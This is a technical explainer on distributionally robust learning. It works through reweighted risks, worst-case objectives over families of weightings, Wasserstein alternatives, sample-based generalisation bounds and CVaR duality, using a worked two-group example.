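# Distributionally robust learning: choosing one predictor against a family of reweighted training distributions

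## Reweighting the training distribution and minimising the worst case

Distributionally robust learning is the part of machine learning and statistics that deals with predictors whose future data may differ from their training data. A predictor is any rule that turns an input, such as a scan or a sentence, into a guess. Most learning methods look for the rule with the smallest average error on the training examples, but a rule with a low average error can still fail on a small part of the population. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) gives the example of speech recognisers that work poorly for people with minority accents. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) takes a set of distributions that might arise in deployment and chooses the predictor with the smallest worst-case error across the set.

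Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 Soyster proposed planning for the worst value in a set, without using probabilities. This approach, called robust optimisation, received little attention until the late 1990s. Its plans tend to be overcautious because it treats every value in the set alike, however unlikely. DRO keeps the probabilities but allows for uncertainty about exactly which ones are right. Early versions considered all distributions with a given mean and variance, including some very odd ones. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues switched to neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, usually the observed data, and machine learning researchers began using the method seriously in the same decade. Researchers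 in control theory and economics had by then developed similar formulations independently.

### What an average can hide

Let z be an example, such as an input with its correct label, and let f be a predictor. The loss ℓ(f, z) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly f does on z. The usual choice for yes/no problems is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of f is its expected loss under a stated distribution. With the 0–1 loss and the training distribution P, the risk is the error rate across the population the training data come from.

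The learner does not know P, but has n examples from it and can compute the empirical risk, the average loss of f over those examples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the predictor with the smallest empirical risk. The difference between a predictor's true and empirical risk is its generalisation gap, and ERM works when this gap is small.

All of this assumes that deployment data also come from P. For the case where they don't, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) bound ERM's excess loss at deployment in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. Their bound grows in proportion to the distance between the training and deployment distributions. They also give an example where the loss itself grows this way, so a better proof could not remove the distance term from the bound.

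A small example shows the problem. A population has two groups. Group A makes up 90% of it and group B 10%. The learner can choose between two predictors:

| | Error on A | Error on B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 2% | 40% | 5.8% |
| f2 | 8% | 10% | 8.2% |

With enough data ERM picks f1, which is the correct choice if deployment looks like training. Among 10,000 people, f1 makes 580 mistakes and f2 makes 820. But 400 of f1's mistakes fall on the 1,000 people in group B, where f2 would make only 100. A learner that minimises worst-group error therefore picks f2, whose worst-group error is 10% against f1's 40%, although its average error is 2.4 percentage points higher. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the mix of groups is to change and how much one minds a 40% error rate for a tenth of the population, neither of which can be determined from the training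 data.

### Weightings

DRO handles changes like this by reweighting. A weighting is a function w that gives every possible example a non-negative number and has mean one under P. Multiplying P by w produces a new distribution Q, in which an example with w(z) = 2 turns up twice as often as before and an example with w(z) = 0 never turns up. The condition on the mean keeps the total probability at one. In probability theory w is the density ratio of Q to P. The reweighted risk is

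R_w(f) = E[w(z) ℓ(f, z)],

where the expectation is still over the training distribution. That last point is what makes the method usable, because a learner with training data only can estimate R_w(f) by averaging w(z) ℓ(f, z) over the sample. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, set the problem up in this form, although they go on to argue for regret as the objective.

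Now fix a weight family W, the set of weightings against which the learner wants protection. The worst-case risk of f is the largest R_w(f) over w in W, and DRO solves

minimise over f: the maximum over w in W of R_w(f).

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) describe this as a game in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*. The learner commits to a predictor, then an adversary chooses the reweighting in the family that gives that predictor the highest risk. The adversary is hypothetical and serves to produce a guarantee. If the worst-case risk of f is 10%, then the error of f is at most 10% under every distribution in the family, including the deployment distribution if it belongs to the family.

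In the two-group example, suppose group B's share at deployment is q instead of 10%, and the distribution within each group stays the same. The corresponding weighting is 10q on B and (1 − q)/0.9 on A. The error of f1 becomes 2 + 38q per cent and that of f2 becomes 8 + 2q per cent. These are equal at q = 1/6, so f2 is the better predictor when B makes up more than about 17% of the population. At the extreme, q = 1, the weighting is 10 on B and 0 on A, and if W contains this weighting, the minimax learner picks f2.

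Large weights make the estimated loss noisier. Because the loss never exceeds 1, the sample average of w(z) ℓ(f, z) has variance at most E[w²]/n, where E[w²] is the second moment of the weighting. Without weights the corresponding bound is 1/n, so n weighted examples carry roughly as much information as n/E[w²] unweighted ones, and n/E[w²] is called the effective sample size. For the weighting that isolates B, the second moment is 0.1 × 10² = 10, so 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of 1,000. This matches the roughly 1,000 examples that come from group B, since the weighting discards the rest. For f2, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points when estimating its average error and about 1 point when estimating its error on B. Milder shifts reduce the effective sample size less. If B's share rises only to one half, the second moment is 2.8 and the effective sample size is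 3,600. The leading term of Agarwal and Zhang's error bound also grows with the square root of E[w²]/n.

### Which weightings to allow

Five kinds of weight family cover most of the literature.

- **A finite list.** The learner names a handful of candidate deployment distributions and writes down the weighting for each. Agarwal and Zhang prove their main theorems for this case, which they consider reasonable for many problems where a model moves from one domain to another.
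- **Mixtures of groups.** The training distribution is a mixture of known groups, and the family contains every way of changing the proportions. A mixture's risk is an average of group risks, so the worst mixture is always a single group, and the worst-case risk is the risk on the worst group. This is group DRO.
- **Capped weights.** Any weighting qualifies as long as it never exceeds a cap B. The adversary then does best by piling the maximum weight on the examples with the largest losses, and the worst-case risk is the average loss over the worst 1/B of cases. People in finance know this quantity as conditional value at risk (CVaR).
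- **Divergence balls.** An f-divergence measures how far w strays from 1 by averaging a convex function of it, and the ball contains every weighting whose divergence stays within a set radius. With the function (w − 1)² this is the χ²-divergence, which equals the second moment minus one. With w log w it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weighting that isolates B lies at a χ²-divergence of 9 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 2.3.
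- **Functions of the inputs only.** The weight may depend on the input but not on the label. This describes covariate shift, where new kinds of input become common while the relation between input and label stays fixed. The adversary can't single out the mislabelled examples, because two examples with the same input get the same weight.

It is tempting to think that a larger family is just a safer version of a smaller one. The two-group example shows otherwise. Here are the worst-case errors of the two predictors under several families, with the 0–1 loss throughout:

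| Weight family | f1 | f2 | Minimax choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reweighting (ERM) | 5.8% | 8.2% | f1 |
| Mixtures of A and B with B at most 15% | 7.7% | 8.3% | f1 |
| All mixtures of A and B | 40% | 10% | f2 |
| Weights capped at 10 | 58% | 82% | f1 |
| χ²-divergence at most 9 | 76% | 91% | f1 |

The last two families both contain the weighting that isolates group B, but the learner returns to f1 under each because they also contain many other weightings. An adversary who can put a weight of 10 on any tenth of the population will put it on the predictor's mistakes, whether or not they fall in group B. This raises f1's error from 5.8% to 58% and f2's from 8.2% to 82%. The predictor with fewer mistakes overall therefore has the lower worst-case error, and that is the predictor ERM already chooses.

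Hu and colleagues proved this in general. Under the 0–1 loss, the worst-case risk over a divergence ball ranks predictors exactly as their ordinary risk does, as long as the worst-case risk stays below one. Because the 0–1 loss is hard to optimise, classifiers are trained in practice on smooth substitutes. For the common ones, they show that the robust learner still targets the classifier that is best for the training distribution, though these results need stronger assumptions or are weaker. They attribute the problem to the losses used in classification and to a family of shifts that is too flexible. The objection is much weaker for regression, where the test loss is usually the same as the training loss, but they warn that the robust fit can become very sensitive to outliers.

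So protecting group B requires a family defined in terms of that group. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization (2026)*, which works with group mixtures, reasonably calls the choice of weights a "subjective design choice", made for lack of knowledge about the test distribution. The size of the family is also a choice. Li and colleagues interpret the radius as the largest shift the learner treats as plausible. If the radius is too small, the family excludes the real deployment distribution, and if it is too large, the learner guards against shifts that won't happen.

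Papers on divergence balls also use the radius for two different purposes. In one line of work, the target is the ordinary risk under P, so the ball only has to cover sampling error, and its radius shrinks as the sample grows. Duchi and Namkoong keep the radius fixed, because a real difference between training and deployment doesn't go away with more training data, and only a fixed radius keeps protecting against it as the sample grows.

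### What no reweighting can do

Reweighting multiplies the probabilities in P, so a kind of example that has probability zero under P still has probability zero after any reweighting. If the population at deployment contains a group C that was absent from training, f1 and f2 could both be wrong about every member of C, and no weight family, however large, would reveal these errors.

The same limit bites harder on a finite sample, where the adversary can only move weight among the examples that the learner happens to hold. With 20 examples from the two-group population there is a 12% chance that none comes from B, and then the B problem is invisible. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance (2016)* counts this as a well-known shortcoming of divergence balls: a ball around a discrete set of data points contains no continuous distribution at all, even if the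 truth is continuous. (Strictly, some divergences, total variation among them, stay finite when probability moves to new places. Kuhn and colleagues note that the literature often rules such moves out by an extra condition.)

Wasserstein balls avoid the problem by moving examples instead of reweighting them. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand, with one turned into the other by moving grains. Moving a grain takes work that depends on how far it travels. In the simplest version, where work is just distance, the Wasserstein distance is the least total work needed. The ball of radius r contains every distribution that the adversary can build from P with at most r work, including distributions that put probability where P has none.

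Lee and Raginsky (2018) give an example in *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein distances*. Training examples are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, but numbers up to 2 are possible. One predictor has loss 1 everywhere. The other has loss 0 below 1 and a larger loss, say 5, from 1 upwards. The second predictor has risk 0 under every reweighting of the training distribution. An adversary who can move examples is able to raise that risk. Moving the top 20% of them up to 1 takes an average distance of 0.1, so the new distribution is at Wasserstein distance 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 from the old one, and the second predictor's risk becomes 0.2 × 5 = 1. For any radius above 0.02, the Wasserstein learner therefore prefers the first predictor, while a learner who only reweights always prefers the second, however large the weights.

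This approach requires someone to decide what counts as a short move, which is easy for numbers on a line and much harder for photographs or sentences. Duchi and Namkoong add that tractable versions of the problem exist only in restrictive cases. A large radius can also make the data irrelevant. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result on investment portfolios in which, as the radius grows without limit, the best plan is to split the money equally among all the assets, whatever their history. A newer option is to use a generative model to produce the bad cases. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) searches over the distributions that a diffusion model (a type of image generator) can produce, which reach beyond the training examples while staying consistent with them.

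Reweighting is the natural tool for changes in the proportions of known groups. To cover the same changes, a Wasserstein ball would have to be wide enough to allow moving probability mass from group A to group B. The radius needed depends on how different the two groups look, and a ball that wide would also contain many other distributions.

### From the population to a sample

So far we have taken the risks of f1 and f2 as given. In practice, a learner has to estimate them, and statistical learning theory has a few tools for bounding the error in these estimates.

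Concentration is the tendency of an average over many independent examples to land near its expected value. For one fixed predictor with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the generalisation gap exceeding ε in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and ε equal to 2 percentage points, the bound is about 1 in 1,500.

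The law of large numbers covers a predictor fixed before the data arrive, but a learner chooses its predictor afterwards. Suppose 1,000 useless predictors each guess at random on ten yes/no examples. Any one of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is 62%, and ERM will then select a predictor that did. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, explains that such a learner needs a stronger guarantee. This guarantee, called uniform convergence, is that with high probability the generalisation gap is small for every predictor in the class at once. If every gap is below 2 points, the predictor ERM selects has a true risk within 4 points of the best in the class.

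The simplest way to bound the gap for all the predictors at once is the union bound, which says that the chance of any of several events is at most the sum of their chances. If each of 100 predictors has a 1 in 1,500 chance of a bad gap, the chance that any of them has one is at most 1 in 15. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that the margin of error depends on the number of predictors only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one predictor and 3.0 points for a million.

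Most classes of predictors are infinite, so their members can't be counted. A covering number instead counts the representatives needed to have one within a chosen distance of every predictor. For example, there are infinitely many predictors that ignore the input and always output the same number between 0 and 1, but each lies within 0.05 of one of the ten values 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. The covering number at distance 0.05 is therefore 10. If small changes in the output change the loss only slightly, a union bound over these ten representatives extends to the whole class, with a small allowance for each predictor's distance to the nearest one.

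Another count, for classes of yes/no rules, is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes inside this interval, no outside" can label two points on a line in all four ways. With three points, they can't label the outer two yes and the middle one no, so their VC dimension is 2. For straight-line boundaries in the plane it is 3. *Mathematical theory of deep learning (2024)* gives a bound, based on the VC dimension, that holds for every rule in the class at once. For intervals and 10,000 examples, it allows a gap of about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is loose but finite. The VC dimension doesn't always follow the number of parameters. A class of sine curves with one adjustable parameter has infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg explains that uniform convergence over all possible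 distributions holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite, so it fails for this class.

In distributionally robust learning, both the predictor and the adversary's weighting depend on the sample. The weighting can therefore fit chance patterns in the data, just as ERM can.

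## Why the sample must be accurate for every predictor and every weighting at once

The learner can't compute R_w(f), so it works with the sample average

R̂_w(f) = (1/n) Σ w(zᵢ) ℓ(f, zᵢ).

If a predictor f and a weighting w are fixed before the data arrive, the sample estimate of their risk has expected value R_w(f). But the learner fits its predictor f̂ to the sample, and the adversary then chooses the weighting that gives f̂ the highest estimated risk on that same sample. A guarantee for pairs fixed in advance therefore doesn't cover the pair they choose.

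The adversary's search makes the estimated worst-case risk too high. Suppose a population has 20 groups of equal size and a predictor errs on 10% of each. In a sample of 10,000, the estimated error on any one group has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The adversary picks the largest of the 20 estimates, which is typically between 12% and 13%, although the true worst-case risk is 10%. The learner's search pushes the estimate down, because it favours predictors whose largest estimate is low by chance.

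The problem isn't specific to reweighting: *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) deals with it for Wasserstein balls.

### An error of e in the estimates costs at most 2e

Suppose the sample is good enough that R̂_w(f) and R_w(f) differ by at most e for every predictor in the class F and every weighting in W. Let V(f) be the worst-case risk of f, V̂(f) the same maximum computed on the sample, and f* the predictor with the smallest V. Then

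V(f̂) ≤ V̂(f̂) + e ≤ V̂(f*) + e ≤ V(f*) + 2e.

So the worst-case risk of the learner's predictor is within 2e of the best possible. The middle inequality holds because f̂ minimises V̂. The other two follow from the assumption in different ways.

The first inequality concerns f̂ and the weighting that is worst for it on the population. Both depend on the sample, and accuracy over all predictors and all weightings covers every pair that could arise. The last inequality concerns f*, which depends only on the population. The weighting that is worst for f* on the sample still depends on the data, so the estimates must be accurate for every weighting, but only for this one predictor.

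The first inequality needs slightly less than accuracy for all pairs. Each predictor has a truly worst weighting, which depends on the population and not on the sample. It would be enough to have one accurate estimate for each predictor at that weighting and one for each weighting at f*, which makes |F| + |W| estimates instead of |F| × |W|. The usual theorem controls all the pairs anyway, so the error estimates for each possible deployment distribution are reliable, as well as the largest of those estimates.

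### Proving the bound

Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the values, gives a margin proportional to the largest weight. This is too pessimistic when large weights are rare. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. For n independent values between 0 and B with variance at most v, the chance that their average misses its expected value by more than

√(2v ln(2/δ)/n) + B ln(2/δ)/(3n)

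is at most δ.

For a predictor f and a weighting w, the values being averaged are w(z) ℓ(f, z). Suppose every weighting in the family has weights of at most B and a second moment of at most s. Then the values lie between 0 and B, and their variance is at most E[w²], as before, and so at most s. These bounds are enough to show that the sample is accurate for one predictor and one weighting.

For finite F and W, there are |F| × |W| pairs. Allow each a failure chance of δ/(|F||W|). By the union bound, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in F and every weighting in W satisfy

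|R̂_w(f) − R_w(f)| ≤ √(2sL/n) + BL/(3n), where L = ln(2|F||W|/δ).

This is the e of the previous argument, and doubling it gives the guarantee for the learner's worst-case risk.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri proved the bound for many predictors and one known weighting in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), with a slightly larger constant in the second term. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) proves a bound of this kind for weights that depend only on the label. Agarwal and Zhang add the second union bound, over weightings. Their main theorem concerns regret, but they note that the same error terms hold for DRO.

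### Rare groups cost more than long lists

Take 10,000 examples, 1,000 predictors and 95% confidence. A weighting that isolates a 10% group has s = B = 10, and one that isolates a 1% group has s = B = 100. The bound on the gap is then:

| Number of weightings | s and B | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.57 |

Making the list of weightings a thousand times longer adds only 4 percentage points, because L rises from 13.6 to 20.5 and the main term grows with its square root. Making the groups ten times rarer more than triples the bound. To reach 0.57 with 10% groups, the list would need about 10⁵⁴ weightings. To get from 0.57 back to 0.17 with 1% groups, the learner needs 100,000 examples, since the bound depends on s and B only through s/n and B/n. (Hoeffding's inequality would have given 0.26 in the first row and 2.6 in the last, which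 is no use for a risk that can't exceed 1.)

These guarantees are still weak. A gap of 0.17 only ensures that the learner's worst-case risk is within 0.34 of the best. In the earlier two-group example, the worst-case errors of f1 and f2 differ by 0.30, so this bound could not guarantee that the learner picks f2. With only those two predictors and two weightings, one per group, L falls to 5.1 and 2e to about 0.20, which is small enough to guarantee that choice at 95% confidence.

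Part of the looseness comes from treating every loss as if it were 1. Since w ≤ B and ℓ ≤ 1, the square of wℓ is at most B times wℓ, so the variance is also at most B·R_w(f). For a predictor that errs on 10% of a group that makes up 10% of the data, this bounds the variance by 1 instead of 10, and the bound for that predictor and weighting drops from 0.17 to about 0.06. Cortes and colleagues prove a range of such refinements, which trade information about the size of the weights against information about the size of the risk.

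The dependence on s is harder to remove, because a 1% group supplies only about 100 of the 10,000 examples and a better proof cannot add more. Cortes and colleagues also demonstrate the effect in an experiment with a single, fully known weighting. They drew training points from a mixture of two bell curves and reweighted them to match a different mixture. The error fell quickly as the sample grew when the training curves were 0.75 times as wide as the target curves, but it stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training points when they were 0.3 times as wide. For bell curves, the second moment of the weights is finite only if the ratio of training width to target width is above about 0.71.

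Their proposed fix is to divide the examples into bands by weight and replace each example's correct weight with its band's average. Using few bands gives low variance but some bias, and using one band is ordinary ERM. In the 0.75 case this learned faster than the exact weights did. Capping the weights, which is common in practice, had no effect until they capped the largest 1%, and then it made performance worse. Shrinking the weights in W in effect guards against milder shifts than intended.

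### Replacing infinite sets by covers

For an infinite class of predictors, a covering number replaces |F|. Suppose that changing a predictor's output by t changes the loss by at most Kt. If two predictors' outputs differ by at most 1/(nKB) at every input, their weighted losses differ by at most 1/n. Agarwal and Zhang therefore cover F at this distance. They measure distance as the largest difference in outputs over all inputs, so two predictors that are close stay close under every reweighting.

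For neural networks such covers are very large. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, bound their size for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. A naive count grows as 1/ε to the power of S, where ε is the distance and S is the number of parameters. But different parameters can produce the same function. For example, the function stays the same if we double the weights into a hidden unit and halve those out of it, or if we reorder the units in a hidden layer. By accounting for both kinds of duplicate, they reduce the exponent to S − H, where H is the number of hidden units, and divide the total by the number of possible reorderings. They also prove that the exponent can't in general be any lower.

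A small network with 10 inputs and one layer of 50 hidden units has 601 parameters, so the exponent is 551. With K = 1, B = 10 and 10,000 examples, the logarithm of the covering number is about 6,200, ignoring a constant factor in the formula, compared with 6.9 for a class of 1,000 predictors. For a 10% group, the margin is well above 1, and the learner would need roughly seven million examples to reduce it to 0.17. The margin is above 1 even without reweighting, so the problem is mostly that counting representatives works poorly for neural networks.

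A family of weightings can be infinite too. Agarwal and Zhang assume a finite W to keep the proof simple, but the extension takes only a few lines. If two weightings differ by at most 1/n at every example, then, as the loss is at most 1, the true risks they give to any predictor differ by at most 1/n. So do the empirical risks. The two gaps therefore differ by at most 2/n. Moving from a predictor to its representative costs another 2/n at most. Let N_F and N_W be the two covering numbers at these distances. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair then satisfies

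|R̂_w(f) − R_w(f)| ≤ √(2sL/n) + BL/(3n) + 4/n, where L = ln(2 N_F N_W/δ).

With 10,000 examples the extra term is 0.0004, which is negligible. All the real cost is in N_W.

Checking the structure of a family before covering it can reduce the number of weightings to count. All mixtures of k groups count as only k weightings, however finely the proportions vary, because the gap of a mixture is a weighted average of the gaps on the single groups and so can't exceed the largest of those. For example, if group A makes up 90% of the training data and group B makes up 10%, two weightings are enough for all mixtures of A and B. A cover at distance 0.0001 would need about 50,000 representatives, since changing B's share by t changes the weight on B by 10t, and it would add 10.8 to L.

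A cover becomes useful when the allowed proportions form a set with a curved boundary, which has infinitely many corners, so to speak. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, treat such sets for federated learning, where the training data stay spread over many phones or institutions ("clients"). The learner wants protection against any mixture of the clients' distributions in a set Λ. With losses between 0 and 1 and m examples in total, they prove that with high probability all predictors and all mixtures λ in Λ satisfy

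true risk ≤ empirical risk + 2C + ε + √(s(λ) ln(|Λ_ε|/δ)/(2m)).

Here Λ_ε is a cover of Λ at distance ε, and C measures how well the predictors' losses can match random noise under the mixture λ. The "skewness" s(λ) is one plus the χ²-divergence between λ and the sample proportions, which is the second moment again. A mixture that puts all its weight on a client with 10% of the data therefore has a skewness of 10. *Federated Learning with Relative Fairness* (2024) has a similar bound that uses the VC dimension for the predictors and a covering number for the mixtures.

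With thousands of clients and all mixtures allowed, the smallest client determines the skewness and the guarantee is very weak, consistent with the table above. Mohri and colleagues therefore suggest merging similar clients into larger clusters, though this can hide a client that the predictor serves badly. They also add a penalty to the training objective that discourages mixtures far from the sample proportions.

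### Whether the number of weightings really matters

Agarwal and Zhang suspect that the term ln|W| is unavoidable in general, but their paper gives no lower bound for it. A simple example suggests that they are right.

Suppose there are k equally common groups. In each group the correct answer is "yes" either 55% or 45% of the time, and the learner must find out which for each group separately. The best predictor is wrong 45% of the time in every group. A predictor that chooses the less common answer in even one group has a worst-case error of 55%. With 500 examples from a group, there is about a 1.2% chance that the majority answer in the sample differs from the true majority answer. With 20 such groups, the chance of at least one such mistake is 22%, and with 2,000 groups, about 25 mistakes are expected. To keep the chance of any mistake below δ, the number of examples per group has to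 grow roughly in proportion to ln(k/δ).

Researchers have since proved lower bounds for this kind of problem under the name of multi-distribution learning. A learner faces k distributions and wants a predictor whose worst error across them is within ε of the best possible. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, report a lower bound on the number of examples of order

(d + k ln(min{d, k}/δ))/ε²,

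where d is the VC dimension of the predictor class. They credit it to Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*. It holds even if the learner can choose which distribution each new example comes from. A learner with a fixed sample from an equal mixture has less freedom, so it needs at least as many.

To compare this with the union bound, treat each of the k distributions as a group with a share of 1/k. The weighting that isolates a group has s = k, so the part of the sample size that comes from counting weightings is of order k ln k/ε². When d is at least k, the lower bound contains the same term, so the ln|W| term is needed for groups and a rich enough class of predictors, as suspected. For simpler classes, with d below k, the lower bound has ln d in place of ln k, so a smaller sample may be enough.

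Awasthi and colleagues also give a lower bound of order dk/ε² for learners whose data somebody collected in advance. Here the complexity of the predictors multiplies the number of groups, just as s multiplies the whole of L in the theorem. (A learner that can request examples as it goes avoids this product: *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* reaches (d + k)/ε², up to logarithms.)

The ln|W| term is avoidable for some families. The mixtures of A and B form an infinite family but need no more samples than a list of two. Capped weights and divergence balls have closed forms, so there is no need to count weightings. The claim that the term is unavoidable "in general" must therefore refer to families without such structure.

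More recent bounds haven't removed the dependence on the number of distributions. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026) studies problems with limited label noise, where a single distribution needs only about d/ε examples. Its bound for k distributions still includes a term of order kη/ε², where η measures the noise, and the whole bound is multiplied by a squared logarithm that involves k. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the logarithm is necessary.

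In *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, Chen and Feng (2026) bound the risk of a reweighted classifier through an effective sample size, but for one target distribution at a time, so their bound doesn't have to account for the size of a family of weightings. The learner has some examples from the target and m from a related source. For one class of problems, the source examples are as useful as about ma²/(1 + mτ²) target examples, where a is the strength of the signal that carries over and τ is how far the source's direction may differ from the target's. With a = 1 and τ = 0.1, that never exceeds 100, however large m is. Extra training data makes the estimates under a given weighting more accurate, but the learner can't infer from it how the two distributions are related.

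### Weightings that can single out the sample

The theorem doesn't apply to the family of all weightings capped at B, because this family has no finite cover at small distances. Two cases show how badly the estimates can go wrong. Suppose that any single example has probability zero, as with continuous measurements.

Let one weighting be 0 on the n sample points and 1 everywhere else. The sample points together have probability zero, so this weighting has mean one and belongs to the family. Reweighting by it leaves the distribution unchanged, so the true reweighted risk of f is its ordinary risk. The empirical reweighted risk is 0 because every sample point has weight 0. For a predictor that is always wrong, the gap between the two risks is therefore 1 for any n. The average distance between this weighting and the constant weighting 1 is zero, so a cover of W must require closeness at every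 example, not just on average.

An adversary seeking high risk would never choose that weighting, but it would choose the opposite one. Suppose the loss is always 0.5 and B = 10. Every reweighting of the population then has a risk of 0.5. But a weighting of 10 on the sample points and 1 elsewhere also has mean one, and its empirical risk is 5. This weighting maximises the empirical risk of every predictor, so V̂(f) is always ten times the average loss on the sample, and minimising V̂ is the same as ERM. Photographs and sentences are not strictly continuous, but 10,000 of them are such a tiny share of all possible ones that nearly the same thing happens.

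We can fix this by requiring the weights to average one on the sample as well as in the population. This rules out both weightings, and the empirical value in the second example becomes 0.5, the correct value. V̂(f) is then the CVaR on the sample, which for a cap of 10 is the average loss over the tenth of the examples with the highest loss.

For a single given weighting, the same repair means dividing the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights. If w isolates a group, the result is the average loss over the group's members in the sample. Without the division, a predictor that is wrong on every member of a 10% group gets an estimated error of 100% give or take 3 points, because the number of members in the sample varies. Cortes and colleagues use this effect to prove a lower bound. For a predictor with a loss of 1 everywhere, they show that the gap between estimated and true loss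 is at least √((E[w²] − 1)/(4n)) with some small fixed probability. Dividing by the sum of the weights would make that gap exactly zero, so this proof does not apply to normalised weights.

Normalised estimates are no longer exactly unbiased, because the sum of the weights is random, but the reduction in variance often outweighs the added bias. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) measures this trade-off for recommender systems, where analysts use old logs to estimate how a new ranking method would perform. In a test with rankings of 14 items, normalising a plain weighted average raised the squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0 but cut the variance from 314 to 6.5. In another test, with 32,000 logged examples, normalising halved the variance and barely changed the squared bias. The paper also notes that its theoretical guarantees, which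 it proves for the raw weights, don't carry over directly to normalised ones.

Normalising the weights can't make up for missing data. Cortes and colleagues describe a case in which the training data follow a bell curve centred at 0 and the target is the same curve centred far away. If the centres are 8 standard deviations apart and there are 10,000 examples, the largest training value is usually around 3.8, where the weight is only about 0.2. Nearly all the other weights are far smaller, so the raw estimate of any risk is close to zero, much as in the first example above, though nobody designed this weighting to mislead the learner. Normalising makes the estimate look reasonable, but a single example typically carries more than half of the total weight, so the estimate mostly reflects that example.

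*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a related failure when a learner chooses the weighting. The learner picks a new policy to maximise a normalised estimate of its reward. By moving the policy towards options that the logs don't cover, it can shrink the denominator, which is the sum of the weights, and so raise the estimate without any evidence that the policy is good. The true mean of the weights is then no longer one, which removes the justification for normalising.

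Even with normalised weights, the estimates for individual weightings in the capped family can be far off. In the two-group example, f1 makes about 580 mistakes on a sample of 10,000. One weighting in the family equals 10 on those mistakes, about 0.45 on the rest of the sample and 1 everywhere else, so it averages one on the sample. Its empirical risk is 58%, but its true risk is only 5.8%, because it differs from 1 only on a set of probability zero. Uniform convergence over pairs therefore fails, as it did before the repair. But the true worst-case risk of f1 under this cap is also 58%, as in the earlier table. The learner needs only V̂(f) to be close to V(f) for every predictor, and for capped weights this can hold even when the estimates for single weightings are badly wrong.

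## Divergence balls and why their size need not be counted

For capped weights, the worst-case risk is easy to estimate even though estimates for individual weightings can be badly wrong. This is because the maximum over weightings equals a minimum over a single number, and the same holds for divergence balls.

### Divergence balls limit the moments of the weights

Write φ for the convex function that defines an f-divergence, with φ(1) = 0, so that the ball of radius ρ is the condition E[φ(w)] ≤ ρ. (The usual letter is f, which here stands for the predictor.) Most of the theory uses the Cressie–Read family of divergences, which has one function for each k above 1:

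φ_k(t) = (tᵏ − kt + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)).

Since weights have mean one, the average of φ_k(w) is (E[wᵏ] − 1)/(k(k − 1)). The ball is therefore a limit on the k-th moment of the weights:

E[wᵏ] ≤ cᵏ, where c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k).

With k = 2 this is half of the χ²-divergence used so far, so a χ²-divergence of 9 corresponds to ρ = 4.5. As k falls towards 1, the divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A small k allows rare, very large weights more easily, because wᵏ grows slowly with w. If k grows without limit while c stays fixed, the condition becomes the cap w ≤ c.

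### One number in place of a weighting

The derivation is shortest for capped weights. Write ℓ for the loss of a fixed predictor and (x)₊ for the larger of x and 0, and let η be any number. For every weighting with mean one and values between 0 and B,

E[wℓ] = η + E[w(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + B E[(ℓ − η)₊].

The inequality drops the cases with losses below η and gives the others the largest possible weight. It holds for every η, so the worst-case risk is at most the smallest value of the right-hand side. An adversary can also reach that value. Choose η so that a share 1/B of cases have losses above it, put weight B on those cases and weight 0 on the rest. (Cases with a loss of exactly η can take an intermediate weight if the shares don't work out evenly.) Both sides are then equal, so

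max over w of E[wℓ] = min over η of { η + B E[(ℓ − η)₊] }.

The right-hand side is the standard definition of CVaR. *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) points out that the best η is a quantile of the loss. Suppose the loss is 0.9 on 5% of cases, 0.5 on another 5% and 0.1 on the rest, and the cap is 10. The average loss on the worst tenth of cases is 0.7. The formula gives the same value at η = 0.5, since 0.5 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.7.

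For the Cressie–Read balls, the same first step followed by Hölder's inequality gives an upper bound that the adversary can again reach. Duchi and Namkoong state the result as

worst-case risk = min over η of { η + c (E[(ℓ − η)₊^k*])^(1/k*) }, where k* = k/(k − 1).

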